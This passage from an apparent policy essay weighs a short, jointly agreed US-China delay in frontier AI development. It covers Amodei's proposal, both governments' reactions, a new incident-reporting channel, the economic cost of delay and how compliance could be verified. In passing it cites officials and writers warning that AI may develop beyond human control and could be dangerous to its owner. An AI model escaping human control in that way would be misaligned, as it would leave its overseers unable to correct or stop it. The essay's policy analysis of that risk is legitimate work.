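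Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that rivals have many ways to spy on large laboratories, and that governments could draw the line at fully automated AI research instead of waiting for superintelligence. This partly addresses the problem, because frontier projects employ many people and are hard to hide completely. But laboratories are becoming more secure. According to Diario TI, Anthropic now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Measures that make theft harder also make it harder for a rival to monitor or sabotage a laboratory.

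Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement. A government that expects rivals to attack a secret project has reason to let them check that it isn't running one. Without inspections, each side would have to choose between trusting its spies and attacking on suspicion.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

Both governments rejected Amodei's September proposal within days. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He later called efforts to make his administration slow development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

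China objected mainly to the restrictions aimed at it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. A few days earlier, US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, and China's Commerce Ministry replied that the practice was common and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

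Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety means if Washington also restricts China's access to chips. Amodei's plan does not adequately address this objection. For the United States, the export controls are insurance in case China cheats, but for China they mean remaining behind even if it complies.

Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for preventing AI risks, and standards officials have warned that AI may develop beyond human control. The state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed the American companies' slowdown as an attempt to blunt Chinese competition, but it supported cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone and welcomed the planned dialogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters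 Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

Trump and Xi Jinping met later in September. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that their governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and planned a further exchange by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Neither country has to give up any growth to use it, and it could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which matters a great deal if either government takes sabotage seriously.

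In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. The accord supports steps similar to the outside evaluators that Amodei wants, but the Associated Press describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. The accord doesn't slow the companies down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its own. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for the mandatory waiting period.

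### Does a high cost make restraint impossible?

Amodei has argued that AI's economic and military value is so great, and enforcement so weak, that he can't see how anyone could persuade rivals to stop. The argument is strong against a halt lasting decades, especially if AI would bring explosive growth. Such a halt would require a government to give up enormous wealth every year, and its successors to keep doing so.

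The argument is much weaker against a short joint delay. The more valuable AI is, the more a country gives up in an agreement, but also the more it could lose if its rival won a race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei seems to be objecting to a pause that China doesn't join, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included everyone. Kokotajlo adds that AI is more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are. A government that believed this would have a reason to slow its own labs whatever its rival did.

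The September reactions also suggest that concern about relative power is a bigger obstacle than cost. Both governments publicly objected that a slowdown would weaken their relative position. Economic fears may have influenced them privately, as reports about Trump and the stock market suggest. But a lower estimate of lost GDP would not have addressed China's complaint about containment or Trump's fear of losing a race.

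If AI's gains are modest, narrow restraint costs little because current AI stays in use, as its supporters say. During a long freeze, existing models could still deliver most of the gain in Anthropic's modest scenario, but only about a ninth of the gain in the extreme one. Delaying the extreme scenario by five months could cost up to $4.5 trillion, or about 14 percent of a year's US GDP. Automated AI research, which the waiting period would restrict, would also drive the fastest growth, so anyone who expects explosive growth should expect a narrow rule to be expensive.

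Even that cost could be worth paying. To break even, a five-month delay would need to reduce extinction risk by between about 0.02 and 1.1 percentage points, based on the earlier thresholds for a one-year delay (own arithmetic). *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but accepts that the costs may sometimes outweigh the benefits.

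If the delay is short and both countries accept it, the case for narrow restraint is stronger than the case that cost makes restraint impossible. The main problem is verification, because the cheapest concessions are among the hardest to prove. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, but they need access to a laboratory's research to tell whether an AI system is helping to build its successor.

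Governments could start by requiring declared data centres to reserve a minimum share of their compute for serving customers. Companies would keep selling AI, inspectors could check most of the computing power without reading the code, and neither country would have to give up its best existing models. China would still have little reason to accept if the United States kept tightening its chip controls. The United States could offer to hold those controls at their current level during the agreement, which would be a smaller concession than sharing its models and would partly answer Lee's question.
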